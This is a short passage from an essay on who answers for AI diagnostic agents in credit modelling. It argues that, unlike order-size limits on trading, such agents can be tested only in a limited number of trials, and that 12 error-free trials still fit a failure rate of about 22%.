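The comparison with trading controls is weaker for agents that diagnose causes. A limit on order size has a clear specification, and engineers can test it on almost every kind of order. Nobody can list all the ways a credit model might fail, so the owner of a diagnostic agent has to rely on a limited number of trials. As the calculation for Ahmadi Achachlouei's protocol showed, even 12 trials without a serious error are compatible with a failure rate of about 22%. An owner can reasonably answer for a recalibration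 tool with narrow limits and a long record. If she lets a new agent choose any repair, she can still take the blame, but she can't know how often it will be wrong.
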